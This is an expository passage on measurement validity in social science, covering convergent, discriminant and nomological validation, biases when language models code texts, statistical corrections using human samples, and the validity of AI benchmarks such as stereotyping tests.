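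Suppose two other compilers each supply one rating, with a loading of 0.8 on democracy and no bias in common with anyone. Call the first compiler's ratings 1 and 2, and the others 3 and 4. Every correlation except the one between 1 and 2 is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The correlation between two unbiased ratings is the product of their loadings on democracy, so the researcher can work out the loading of rating 1:

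(loading of rating 1)² = *r*₁₃ × *r*₁₄ / *r*₃₄ = 0.64 × 0.64 / 0.64 = 0.64

The loading is therefore 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.8 for rating 2. If the first compiler's ratings had only democracy in common, they would correlate at 0.64. They actually correlate at 0.89, and in the model the extra 0.25 comes from something specific to that compiler.

The method cannot detect a bias that all the compilers share. If all four ratings had a loading of 0.5 on the same sympathies, all the correlations would be 0.89. The calculation would give each rating a loading of √0.89, or 0.94, on "democracy", and there would be no excess correlation to indicate the bias. Adding more compilers with similar sympathies would not help.

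Bollen and Pamela Paxton applied models of this kind to eight indicators of democracy from data sets by Arthur Banks, Raymond Gastil and Leonard Sussman. For each indicator, they estimated how much of the variance came from democracy, from systematic error and from random error. They then looked for the sources of the systematic error. According to Adcock and Collier's summary, Gastil's indicators had a "conservative" bias. Relative to the countries' estimated levels of democracy, the scores were too high for Catholic countries and traditional monarchies and too low for Marxist-Leninist states.

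Most Marxist-Leninist states were undemocratic, so a low score alone was not a sign of bias, but Gastil's scores were lower than the model's estimate of democracy would predict. However, that estimate depends on the other compilers' ratings. If they were all too generous to these states, an accurate compiler would look conservative.

A model may treat part of the concept as bias. If one compiler's two ratings both give extra weight to religious freedom, they will correlate more highly with each other than with other compilers' ratings. Whether that is an error depends on whether the researcher's definition of democracy includes religious freedom. Campbell and Fiske similarly noted that a tendency to agree with every statement, which one tester treats as a nuisance, may be the trait another wants to measure. Marsh and colleagues therefore recommend giving traits and methods equal standing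 in the analysis. That suits the Canadian ratings, because text and video arguably convey two different kinds of intensity rather than providing two ways to measure the same kind.

The models can also be hard to estimate. The one closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea gives every trait and every method its own latent variable. Marsh and colleagues report that it often fails to reach a solution, or produces impossible results such as negative variances, even with data simulated to fit it. They propose a simpler approach in which researchers measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, correct the correlations for random measurement error, and then test Campbell and Fiske's comparisons on them. This removes some of the matrix's weaknesses, but researchers still have to choose methods that don't all share the same bias.

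### Why good indicators may correlate weakly

A low correlation between two indicators may only mean that both are weak. If each has a loading of 0.4 on the concept and they share nothing else, they correlate at 0.16, and a researcher might reasonably want to throw both away. But ten such indicators added together would correlate with the concept at:

(10 × 0.4) / √(10 + 90 × 0.16) = 4 / 4.94 = 0.81

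The numerator is what the ten indicators share with the concept. The denominator is the standard deviation of their total, computed from ten variances of 1 and 90 correlations of 0.16 (each of the 45 pairs counts twice). When the indicators are added together, their random errors partly cancel, while the small part they share adds up.

Some indicators don't need to correlate with each other. Bollen and Richard Lennox explained in 1991 that the usual expectation of agreement applies to reflective models, where the indicators are effects of the concept, and not to formative ones. Suppose a researcher measures how much company people have by adding the hours they spend with friends to the hours they spend with relatives. Someone who spends Saturday with her friends can't spend it with her parents, so the two figures may well correlate negatively even though both belong in the total.

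The researcher can still use convergent validation, but she should apply it to the whole index. For example, she could compare the index's total hours of company with totals from diaries that people keep for a week.

### Do human ratings deserve to be the standard?

Criterion validation is the special case of convergent validation in which a researcher trusts one indicator enough to judge the others by it. If a new indicator disagrees with the trusted one, the researcher concludes that the new one is wrong, whereas in an ordinary convergent test either could be wrong.

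Researchers usually check measures of text against a panel of human coders. Wouter van Atteveldt, Mariken van der Velden and Mark Boukes used this standard in 2021 to compare ways of measuring sentiment in Dutch headlines about the economy. Trained coders and crowd workers did best, machine learning came next, and none of the word lists they tried was good enough. Cochrane and colleagues got similarly modest results with their Canadian transcripts. Their best tool was a word list generated automatically by measuring whether each word appeared in contexts more like those of "good" and "excellent" or those of "bad" and "terrible". It correctly classified 74 percent of sentences as positive or negative and explained about 41 percent of the variance in the readers' ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64.

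These results are now mainly of historical interest. In Licht's tests on part of the same collection, Qwen 3 Omni Instruct's ratings of valence from transcripts correlated at 0.91 with human ratings. As models come closer to human ratings, the quality of those ratings matters more. A tool that correlates at 0.64 with a panel clearly needs improvement, but at 0.91 some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the panel's ratings. Licht and colleagues found signs of this when people reviewed disputed pairs of immigration answers and mostly agreed with the model.

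Human coders can also misunderstand what people meant. Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Glazier, Boydstun and Feezell, which compared survey respondents' categorisations of their own written answers with those of trained coders. Agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46. Kappa is 0 when two sets of codes agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. If chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.46 means 73 percent of the answers were coded the same way. A model that matched the trained coders perfectly would have differed from the respondents' own categories as often as the coders did.

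### When people and models share a mistake

People and models may agree because both rely on the same misleading clue. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and human judges read transcripts from 964 speed dates and predict how well the dates had gone. They then compared the predictions with what happened, including whether the couple exchanged contact details. ChatGPT predicted the outcomes about as well as the human judges, but neither did well. According to Pita's summary, ChatGPT's predictions correlated with the judges' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated with the outcome at only about 0.12.

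If their predictions had only the outcome in common, they would correlate at just 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.01. Nearly all of their agreement must therefore have come from something else. Pita traces part of this agreement to negative words such as "not", which both took as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts such words weakly predicted attraction.

The outcome isn't a perfect standard for attraction either. People may give out a phone number to be polite or withhold it because they are shy, and a couple can exchange details only if both want to. Attraction may also show more in people's faces than in their words. These are good reasons not to expect a high correlation with the outcome, but they don't explain why the model agreed more closely with the judges than either did with the outcome. A researcher who had only the judges' ratings would have overestimated how well the model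 detects attraction.

Halo effects may be another shared mistake. In a study described in PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*, ChatGPT judged which of two faces was more attractive, then compared them on intelligence, sociability and confidence. In 92.5 percent of the comparisons, it chose the more attractive face for at least one of these three traits. Tossing a coin for each trait would produce 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, so the result is rather weak evidence that the model shares the human halo effect.

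### Asking the people who wrote the text

Researchers can sometimes ask the people who wrote the texts for their own ratings, as in the study of baseball fans who rated their day from 0 to 10 and then explained the rating. Hong and colleagues ran both a convergent and a discriminant check on these data. GPT-4.1's estimates correlated at 0.82 with the fans' overall ratings, and less strongly with their ratings of particular things such as parking, food or staff. The estimates therefore measured something close to overall satisfaction, and not just satisfaction with one part of the day.

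Its estimates were still about a point too low on average, and *The signal is the ceiling* then tested whether a better prompt or a newer model would help. The new prompt told the model to look for an overall verdict, weigh the good against the bad, and not overweight minor complaints. The share of estimates within one point of the fan's rating rose only from 67 to 69 percent. With GPT-5.2 and the same new prompt, it fell back to 67 percent. When the best version missed by more than a point, its estimate was too low 86 percent of the time.

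The kind of comment mattered much more. The best version came within one point of the fan's rating for 86 percent of comments with only positive keywords, but for only 44 percent of those with only negative ones. One fan enjoyed an exciting win but had a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor. The fan rated the day an 8, while the model estimated a 4. Hong and colleagues conclude that part of the gap will remain whatever the prompt or model, because fans don't record how much a complaint mattered to them.

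That is probably true of some comments, but these results don't show how many. The study compared two prompts and three OpenAI models, which newer models have since replaced, and the three may simply have shared a tendency to score comments too low when they contain complaints. A better test would have people read the same comments and guess the ratings. If people also guessed 4 for the fan with the vendor, the missing information probably isn't in her comment, but if they guessed 7 or 8, the model misread it.

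The right standard also depends on the concept. If a team wants to know how satisfied its fans say they are, the fans' own ratings are the closest it can get to a direct measure. Those ratings are a poor standard for how serious the complaints are, because a fan who queued for an hour may still give a 10. Careful readers' judgments of the comments would be a better standard. The European consultation on AI raised the same problem, since organisations' survey answers and their public submissions seemed to capture different things.

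### When human perception is the concept

A researcher can answer all these doubts about human ratings by defining arousal as how intense a speech seems to the people who watch it, since their perception is then what she wants to measure. As a group, viewers can hardly be wrong about how a politician seems to them, even if they misjudge what he feels. Perceived arousal is often the right concept anyway for studying how speeches affect audiences, because voters react to the anger they see.

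Defining the concept as perceived intensity also changes what counts as bias. Licht could not tell whether the raters were biased when they scored female actors as more intense than male ones. Under this definition, that question doesn't matter for validity, because the difference is part of what the researcher wants to measure, and a model that removed it would be less accurate. But a researcher who wants to know whether female politicians really are more emotional can't rely on this definition, and one who adopts it should not draw conclusions about how emotional they really are.

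Under this reply, it also matters whose perception the ratings represent. Three doctoral students in Canada may see a speech differently from retired voters or the speaker's own supporters. To measure how intense a speech seems to voters, a researcher needs ratings from a reasonable sample of voters, and those raters need to have watched the speech if that is how voters encountered it. Readers' ratings of a transcript are also perceptions, but in the Canadian data they reveal little about what viewers perceive.

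The reply is much weaker for concepts that a codebook defines. If negativity means criticism of an opposing candidate, an ad either contains such criticism or it doesn't, and a whole panel can miss it. Redefining negativity as whatever viewers find negative would make the panel right by definition, but the scores would no longer measure how often candidates attack each other.

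## Nomological validation and the use of scores to test causal claims

A researcher can also check a measure against a causal claim she already accepts. If psychologists are confident that people grow more anxious before surgery, a good anxiety questionnaire should give higher scores the night before an operation than a month after it. If the scores don't change, the questionnaire probably doesn't measure anxiety well.

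Adcock and Collier sum up nomological validation in *Measurement Validity* as "Assume the Hypothesis, Evaluate the Measure", or AHEM. Ordinarily, researchers do the opposite and assume that the measure works in order to test the hypothesis.

### The network behind the test

Nomological validation goes back to a 1955 article by Cronbach and Meehl, who asked how psychologists could validate a test of a trait that nobody can observe directly. They answered that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a system of laws (*nomos* is Greek for "law") that relate constructs to one another or to things people can observe.

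A small network for anxiety might consist of the laws that threats make people anxious, that anxious people do worse on difficult tasks, and that anxious people score high on the questionnaire. From these laws a psychologist can predict that threatened people will score high and do badly on a hard puzzle, and then observe whether they do. If the prediction fails, the fault may lie in the questionnaire, in one of the other laws or in the experiment. AHEM narrows the possibilities by treating the causal law as settled.

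Nomological validation, unlike convergent and discriminant validation, relies on a claim that one concept affects another. Adcock and Collier recommend it mainly for measures that have passed the other checks, because two indicators can agree closely and still give different results in a causal test. Kenneth Bollen found this in 1980 when he examined whether an index of democracy should include regime stability.

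The arithmetic allows surprisingly large differences. Suppose two democracy indexes correlate at 0.9, and the first correlates at 0.4 with some outcome. The second index's correlation with that outcome can lie anywhere in this range:

(0.9 × 0.4) ± √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.4²)) = 0.36 ± 0.40

It could therefore be as high as 0.76 or slightly below zero. A researcher who treats the indexes as "practically the same" could reach a different conclusion depending on which one she chooses.

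### Democracy and war

In 2000, Zachary Elkins applied nomological validation to the dispute over whether to measure democracy in degrees or as either present or absent. Defenders of the two-category measure had offered convergent evidence by showing that it was strongly associated with graded measures. Elkins compared the two kinds of measure by using each to test the democratic peace, the hypothesis that democracies are about as prone to conflict as other countries but do not fight one another.

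The graded measure strongly supported the hypothesis. The two-category measure gave no statistically significant support, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily have produced a pattern like the one in the data. Adcock and Collier count this as evidence that the graded measure is more valid, because its results fit a causal claim that scholars accept.

The result is a good reason to use graded scores in research on war, but it doesn't show that democracy is inherently a matter of degree. Splitting any graded variable into two categories discards information. If two variables follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.30, splitting one at its middle lowers the correlation to about 0.24, and a researcher needs over 50% more cases to detect it. Democracy scores don't follow a bell curve, but the two-category measure probably lost some information this way. Also, finding a significant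 result with one measure but not the other doesn't establish that the measures differ by more than chance.

Someone who thinks that regimes cannot be half-democratic can also reply that the hypothesis is about pairs of democracies, so testing whether a country rated 6 is more peaceful towards a country rated 7 than towards one rated 3 tests a different hypothesis. Elkins's evidence can't settle this dispute, because the dispute is partly about the concept of democracy.

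### Power-sharing in India

Researchers can use the same reasoning on a single case. Arend Lijphart argued in 1996 that India was a consociational democracy, one in which the leaders of deeply divided groups share power. He first compared India with the definition, then observed that it had the conditions that scholars generally believed to produce such regimes.

How much the second step adds depends on how common those conditions are in countries that are not consociational democracies. If 80 percent of consociational democracies and 40 percent of other countries have them, finding them in India would double the odds that India is consociational, raising a probability of 50 percent to 67 percent. If nearly every country had them, the finding would add almost nothing.

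India had also been an exception to Lijphart's theory that deeply divided societies need power-sharing to remain democratic. Classifying India as consociational removes the exception. The classification may still be correct, but Lijphart had an interest in reaching it, so it should be judged mainly by how well India fits the definition of consociationalism.

In his history of absolutism, Perry Anderson uses effects instead of causes to support a classification. He classed Japan from about the fourteenth century as feudal, partly because its economy later developed much as Europe's did after feudalism, and his theory explains that development as a legacy of feudalism. The inference depends on the theory being right, since Japan might have developed this way for other reasons.

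### Circularity, the other variable and the shortage of laws

Many scholars distrust nomological validation because it looks circular. If Elkins prefers the graded measure because it supports the democratic peace, he can't then cite results from that measure as evidence for the democratic peace. Adcock and Collier agree, and say researchers should use the validated measure only to test other hypotheses.

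Those hypotheses have to differ enough that the same measurement error is unlikely to support them all. Suppose the graded scores partly reflect how much countries trade, and trade is what keeps them from fighting. The scores would pass the test on war for the wrong reason, and the same error would probably make them "show" that democracies sign more trade agreements.

The test also requires a good measure of the other variable because, as Bollen pointed out, errors in that measure can undermine the conclusion. If democracy and peace truly correlate at 0.50 but the measure of peace has a reliability of only 0.36, even a perfect measure of democracy would correlate with the peace measure at just 0.50 × √0.36, or 0.30. A researcher might then wrongly reject the democracy measure. Adcock and Collier recommend gathering separate evidence on the measure of the other variable, using a latent-variable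 model if there are many cases or detailed knowledge if there are few.

This problem is worse when a language model scores both variables from the same texts. In their study of the European consultation on AI, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina warn that what an organisation writes depends on its concerns about both safety and explainability. Scores for the two concerns can therefore be related in ways that the concerns are not. For example, an organisation with room to discuss only one subject may leave out the other even if it cares about both. Finding the expected relation between two such scores is therefore weak evidence that either is valid.

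The last difficulty is that political science has few well-established causal laws. A researcher should not prefer an index of negative advertising for showing that negative ads reduce turnout, because they may not, and the better index would then show no effect. Adcock and Collier reply that a tentative hypothesis can still help a researcher choose between two indicators, even if it is too weak to justify rejecting one outright. But if the hypothesis is false, it will tend to favour the worse indicator.

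Adcock and Collier add that causal claims are no less secure in principle than claims about measurement, and quote Donald Campbell: "We are like sailors who must repair a rotting ship at sea." The sailors stand on most of the planks while they replace one, and researchers can likewise rely on most of their claims while they test one, then test the others later. This is a fair account of how a mature field can proceed. It is less helpful when a researcher's measure and hypothesis are both new, because she can't rely on either one to test the other.

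### A poor measure that gives the right answer

In Licht's study of speeches in the Canadian House of Commons, the models' arousal scores correlated at best moderately with the human ratings. Yet most of the models reproduced the finding from those ratings that opposition speakers are more aroused than government speakers.

Licht used 325 excerpts to estimate differences in arousal between groups of speakers, holding party and the speakers' other characteristics constant. The table gives the estimates in points on a scale from 1 to 9.

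| Source of scores | Opposition minus government | Men minus women | Aged 45–54 minus aged 24–44 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human ratings | 1.05 | 0.07 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.05 | −0.24 | −0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | 0.65 | −0.17 | −0.61 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | 0.70 | −0.14 | −0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 0.23 | 0.37 | −0.63 |

The scores from every model except Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B showed a clear difference between opposition and government. This is less surprising than it seems, because errors unrelated to whether a speaker is in government or opposition largely cancel out when a researcher averages over many speeches.

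It is also weak evidence that the scores measure arousal. In the invented example below, a program gives every opposition speech a 6 and every government speech a 5, regardless of how the speaker sounds.

| Speech | Side | Human rating | Program's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Opposition | 7 | 6 |
| B | Opposition | 5 | 6 |
| C | Government | 6 | 5 |
| D | Government | 4 | 5 |

The opposition averages 6 and the government 5 in both columns, so the program reproduces the finding exactly. Its correlation with the human ratings is 1 / √(5 × 1), or 0.45, about the same as the best model's in Licht's parliamentary test. A real model could do something similar if it used the fact that opposition members ask the questions and ministers answer them.

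Some evidence suggests that most of the models did more than this. Side, party, gender and age together explained only 11 percent of the variance in the human ratings, so a program that added up points for those characteristics could reach a correlation of at most √0.11, or 0.33. Four of the five models had correlations between 0.35 and 0.40, slightly above that limit, while Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B had 0.28. The margin is small, and a model could have used other clues, such as the topic.

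The comparison isn't quite nomological validation either, because the expected result came from human ratings of the same videos rather than from an independently established law. It mostly tests whether the models agree with the raters about group averages, and Licht presents it only as an illustration. The program in the example would fail a more demanding check that looked for differences within each side, such as whether a minister's scores rise when members are shouting at him.

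The table's other columns are a reason to be careful with the first. The human ratings show no clear difference between men and women, but Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B scores men 0.37 points higher on arousal, a gap more than three times its standard error. All five models also show a larger gap between the two age groups than the human ratings do. A researcher who validated Gemini 3 on the opposition and then used it to study age would have reported a difference more than twice as large as the one in the human ratings.

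### Errors that follow the groups

Errors don't cancel out when they depend on the groups a researcher wants to compare. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found many such errors in a study of 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts in Cox's Bazar. Interviewers asked parents what they hoped for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, and the study used nineteen of their codes, such as religious aspirations, low educational ambition and reliance on God.

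Ashwin and colleagues gave the same task to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two versions of Llama 2, with a definition and four worked examples in each prompt. They then tested whether a model's errors were related to the interviewees' characteristics, including refugee status, education, income and the sex of the eldest child.

ChatGPT's errors were related to those characteristics in ten of the nineteen codes. Chance alone would produce about one such result at the usual 5 percent level. The simpler classifiers that Ashwin and colleagues had trained on the sociologists' codes made errors related to those characteristics in one code.

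Using ChatGPT's codes instead of the sociologists' changed the findings on low educational ambition. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low ambition more often than hosts, and there was no clear difference between parents of sons and parents of daughters. ChatGPT's codes did not show the difference between refugees and hosts, but they showed parents of sons expressing low ambition significantly more often than parents of daughters. A charity that relied on ChatGPT's codes might have designed a programme for the wrong children.

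ChatGPT's overall accuracy was 91 percent, but most codes applied to few answers, so a program that never used a code could also be right most of the time. ChatGPT also applied some codes far too often. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as often in ChatGPT's.

Pita argues that the classifiers' success rules out the difficulty of the task as the cause. Their success shows that a program could avoid most of these errors. But the classifiers had learned from hundreds of interviews with the same population, while ChatGPT had four examples per code, so the comparison doesn't show what ChatGPT was responding to. The bias tests also covered 667 interviews, but Ashwin and colleagues had held back only 200 from the classifiers' training, so the classifiers may have looked better than they were. All the programs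 worked from machine translations into English, and translation errors could differ between refugees and hosts.

These models are long out of date, but the journal version that Ashwin and colleagues published in 2025 also covers Llama 3 and keeps the warning about bias. More recent models can produce similar patterns. In Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's data, Qwen3.5's text scores made business associations seem more concerned about AI, relative to public authorities, than the survey answers did, though part of that difference may reflect how organisations write.

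### How often the choice of model changes the finding

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the problem on a much larger scale. They took 37 coding tasks from 21 data sets and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the human labels with the one from a model's labels.

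GPT-4o did best. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26.3 percent of the time. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it 31.7 percent of the time and reversed it 4.3 percent of the time. Baumann and colleagues give the two situations equal weight:

risk of a wrong conclusion = (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2 = about 31 percent

The smallest models had a risk of about 50 percent, only slightly below the 53 percent for random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by about 40 percent on average.

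The figure of 31 percent probably exaggerates the harm somewhat, because it depends on the human labels being correct and includes every change of significance as a wrong conclusion, even if the evidence barely changed. A second panel of people would sometimes disagree with the first in the same way. Errors were most common near the significance threshold but remained frequent far from it, so borderline cases do not explain them all.

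High accuracy was not enough to prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, a model matched the human labels with an F1 of 0.93 and still had a 50 percent risk of producing a wrong conclusion. The risk was no lower on tasks where human coders agreed with one another more. Whether a prompt contained examples and how detailed it was accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could explain. Wording can still matter, though, because two equally detailed prompts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis.

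A dishonest researcher could choose the model and prompt that give the desired result. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68 percent of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. These rates are high partly because there were so many combinations. With 18 models and five prompts, a researcher has 90 attempts, and 90 independent tests with a 5 percent error rate would produce at least one false positive 99 percent of the time. When Baumann and colleagues kept only the seven best models, false positives were possible for 70 percent of the hypotheses.

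They recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts in advance and report the results from every combination they try. This advice matters especially for nomological validation. A researcher who tries 90 combinations and keeps the one that best confirms an accepted hypothesis has fully followed AHEM, but she may have found only the combination whose errors happened to favor the hypothesis. She could guard against this by using half of her texts to choose the combination and the other half to test the hypothesis again.

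Baumann and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma families, which newer models have since surpassed. Increasing the size of the Llama models from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered their risk by only 5 percentage points, so it is uncertain how much lower the risk is with newer models.

### Correcting the scores with a human sample

If people score a random sample of the texts, a researcher can estimate the model's errors and remove their effect on her results. Egami and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method for this called design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, it replaces each model score with:

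corrected score = model score + (R / p) × (human score − model score)

R is 1 if a person also scored the text and 0 if not, and p is the text's chance of being sampled for human scoring. Texts outside the sample keep their model scores. For texts in the sample, dividing by p weights each one to also represent texts that nobody read.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 ads for negativity and gives them an average of 6.0. People score a random 100 of them, so p is 0.1, and their scores are 0.5 lower than the model's on average. The 100 gaps add up to −50. Dividing by p gives −500, or −0.5 for each of the 1,000 ads. The corrected average is 6.0 − 0.5, or 5.5.

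The method works because R / p averages 1 over all the samples the researcher could have drawn, so on average the model score cancels out and leaves the human score. This holds however bad the model is, as long as the researcher knows p for every text and p is never zero. She can have people read more of the difficult texts, for example, provided she sets the probabilities herself. If they read only the difficult texts, the sample contains no information about errors on the rest.

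The corrected scores are useful only in averages and other statistics. If the model gives an ad a 7 and a person gives it a 5, the ad's corrected score is 7 + 10 × (−2), or −13, which makes no sense as a description of that ad.

The formula corrects each group using a sample of its own texts, so it can remove errors that differ between groups, which a single correction for the whole collection would not. Suppose two parties each ran attacks in 40 percent of their ads, but a model labels 50 percent of one party's ads as attacks. If people read a random 100 of that party's ads and find that the model wrongly labelled 10 as attacks, the corrected figure is 50 − 10, or 40 percent, and the false difference between the parties disappears. In practice the sample might contain 6 or 14 such mistakes, so the corrected figure has a margin of error.

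Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same idea. To estimate an average, it also takes the model's average score over all the texts and adds the average difference, human score minus model score, in the labelled sample.

### What the correction costs

A correction based on few human scores is imprecise. In the example with 1,000 ads, if the gaps between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 2, the average gap in a sample of 100 will typically be off by 2 / √100, or 0.2. The true average human score could easily be 5.2 or 5.8.

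If the model is poor, the simple formula can be less precise than an average of the human scores alone. When human and model scores have the same variance *V* and correlate at *r*, the differences between them have a variance of 2*V*(1 − *r*), which is smaller than *V* only if *r* is above 0.5. With a correlation of 0.46, like that of the best model on the parliamentary speeches, the average of the human scores would be slightly more precise. More elaborate versions of the formula avoid this problem by giving less weight to an unhelpful model.

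Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections reduced false positives to about the rate set by the significance level, but made researchers miss real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Using only 100 human labels produced false positives about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent when human and model labels were combined without a correction. A researcher who mainly wants to avoid false positives may therefore gain little from using a model.

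In Licht's comparison of opposition and government, the correction used human ratings for 75 of the excerpts. It raised Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B's estimate from 0.23 to 0.65 and made it statistically significant. Four of the five estimates moved closer to the 1.05 from the full set of human ratings, while Gemini 3's moved away, from 1.05 to 1.23. The gap between the two age groups hardly changed for any model and remained well above the gap in the human ratings. Some errors of this kind are to be expected with only 75 ratings.

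### When the human scores are wrong

The correction moves the model's results towards what the human coders would have found if they had scored every text. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can therefore be sensitive to errors in the human scores, and that getting accurate human scores may not be feasible in some settings.

In the example of the 1,000 ads, the corrected average was 5.5. Suppose the panel overlooked implied criticism and so scored the ads 1 point too low on average. The true average is then 6.5. The model's uncorrected average of 6.0 was half a point too low, so the correction doubled the error. The researcher's margin of error around 5.5 would account for random sampling error but not for the panel's mistake. Hiring more coders with the same habit would shrink that margin and make the wrong estimate look more certain.

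The Canadian transcripts pose the same problem. A researcher who corrects a model's arousal scores with readers' ratings gets a good estimate of how intense the speeches seem on paper. But readers and viewers hardly agreed about intensity, so the corrected scores could still be wrong about which party sounded angrier.

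## The framework applied to tests of AI systems

When a researcher uses a language model to score campaign ads, the model is part of her indicator. Developers, regulators and customers also want to measure the models themselves, including how well they reason and how often they stereotype people. They usually use a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Reasoning ability and a tendency to stereotype are constructs, so a benchmark can go wrong in the same ways as a democracy index.

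### From fairness to generative AI

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019; conference version 2021) brought ideas about measurement from the social sciences to computer scientists who study unfair software. Jacobs and Wallach argued that many of the harms from such software come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a program measures it. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out undetected crimes.

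Fairness is a contested construct. Journalists showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true, as in this invented example with 100 defendants in each group.

| Group | Reoffend | Rated high risk | High-risk defendants who reoffend | Non-reoffenders rated high risk |
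| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Jacobs and Wallach concluded that the two sides disagreed about what fairness means, and that the mathematics hid this from the people the program affected. Adcock and Collier had made the same distinction between disputes over a definition and disputes over scores, but Jacobs and Wallach did not cite them. They took their questions about validity from Messick, the psychologist Jane Loevinger and several political scientists.

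Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) brought the 2001 framework to tests of AI systems in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They argued that measuring the properties of generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, resembles measuring ideology or democracy. They described their changes to Adcock and Collier's framework as matters of terminology. A longer version, *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), calls its framework a "variant" and adds a fourth process.

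### What changed besides the names

| Adcock and Collier | Wallach and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Background concept | Background concept |
| Systematized concept | Systematized concept, including a list of "indicators" |
| Indicators | Measurement instruments |
| Scores | Measurements |
| Conceptualisation | Systematization |
| Operationalisation | Operationalization |
| Scoring cases | Application |
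| Validation | Interrogation |

The 2025 version of the framework places indicators one level higher than Adcock and Collier do, in the systematized concept. Suppose a team wants to measure how much a system's output demeans women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The systematized concept has to list what to look for, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and state how the counts combine, for example by addition. These counts are the indicators. The instrument is whatever does the counting and adding in practice, such as annotators with written guidelines or a trained classifier. Adcock and Collier would call the whole procedure, including the addition, an indicator.

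The change lets people who can't read code object before anyone builds the classifier. Someone with a disability might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues want users, policymakers and members of marginalised groups to take part at this stage. This partly addresses Schaffer's complaint that the 2001 framework ignores the meanings that matter to the people involved.

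Wallach and colleagues make a larger change by applying the word "validity" to the definition as well. They ask whether the systematized concept reflects the most important parts of the background concept. Adcock and Collier judged scores only against the systematized concept and treated the choice of meaning as a separate argument. If a team left slurs out of its definition of demeaning text, its scores could still be valid under the 2001 rule, even though the concept was poor, but the omission would count against validity in the 2025 version.

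Wallach and colleagues also replace the three types of validation with the seven kinds of validity that Jacobs and Wallach had listed.

| Validity | Question | A problem it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | Do the definition, instrument and measurements look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the list omits slurs |
| Content | Does the definition cover the concept, and the instrument the definition? | A bug leaves one pattern out of the total |
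| Convergent | Do the measurements resemble validated ones of the same or a similar concept? | A validated classifier for the same patterns gives very different counts |
| Discriminant | Do they differ from measurements of other concepts? | The counts almost match a measure of negative tone |
| Hypothesis | Do they support what is already known about the concept? | Demeaning text causes complaints, but the counts are unrelated to complaints |
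| Predictive | Do they predict related things outside the definition? | The counts don't predict whether users had mentioned the groups |
| Consequential | What happens because of the measurement? | A filter based on it suppresses people's accounts of their own lives |

Hypothesis validity is close to nomological validation. Consequential validity comes from Messick, whose view Adcock and Collier did not adopt. The list also includes labels such as "content validity" that Adcock and Collier had tried to retire, though Wallach and colleagues treat each kind of validity as only one of several sources of evidence.

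### Annotators without a definition

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are widely used benchmarks for stereotyping by language models. Both came with a general definition of a stereotype, but according to Wallach and colleagues, neither definition explained what stereotyping looks like in a text. The developers relied on crowdworkers, who had to use their own ideas of a stereotype. The crowdworkers might disagree, for example, about whether a true generalisation about a social group counts as one.

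In an invented example, two systems each produce 100 texts, some with false generalisations about a group and some with true ones.

| System | False generalisations | True generalisations | Rate if only false ones count | Rate if both count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 30 | 10% | 40% |
| B | 20 | 5 | 20% | 25% |

System B stereotypes more under the narrow definition, and system A stereotypes more under the broad one. If half the annotators use each definition and the texts are divided among them at random, the expected rates are 25 percent for A and 22.5 percent for B. If three quarters use the narrow definition, the expected rates are 17.5 percent for A and 21.25 percent for B, which reverses the order. The ranking then depends on the mix of annotators, and neither pair of rates measures stereotyping under a single definition.

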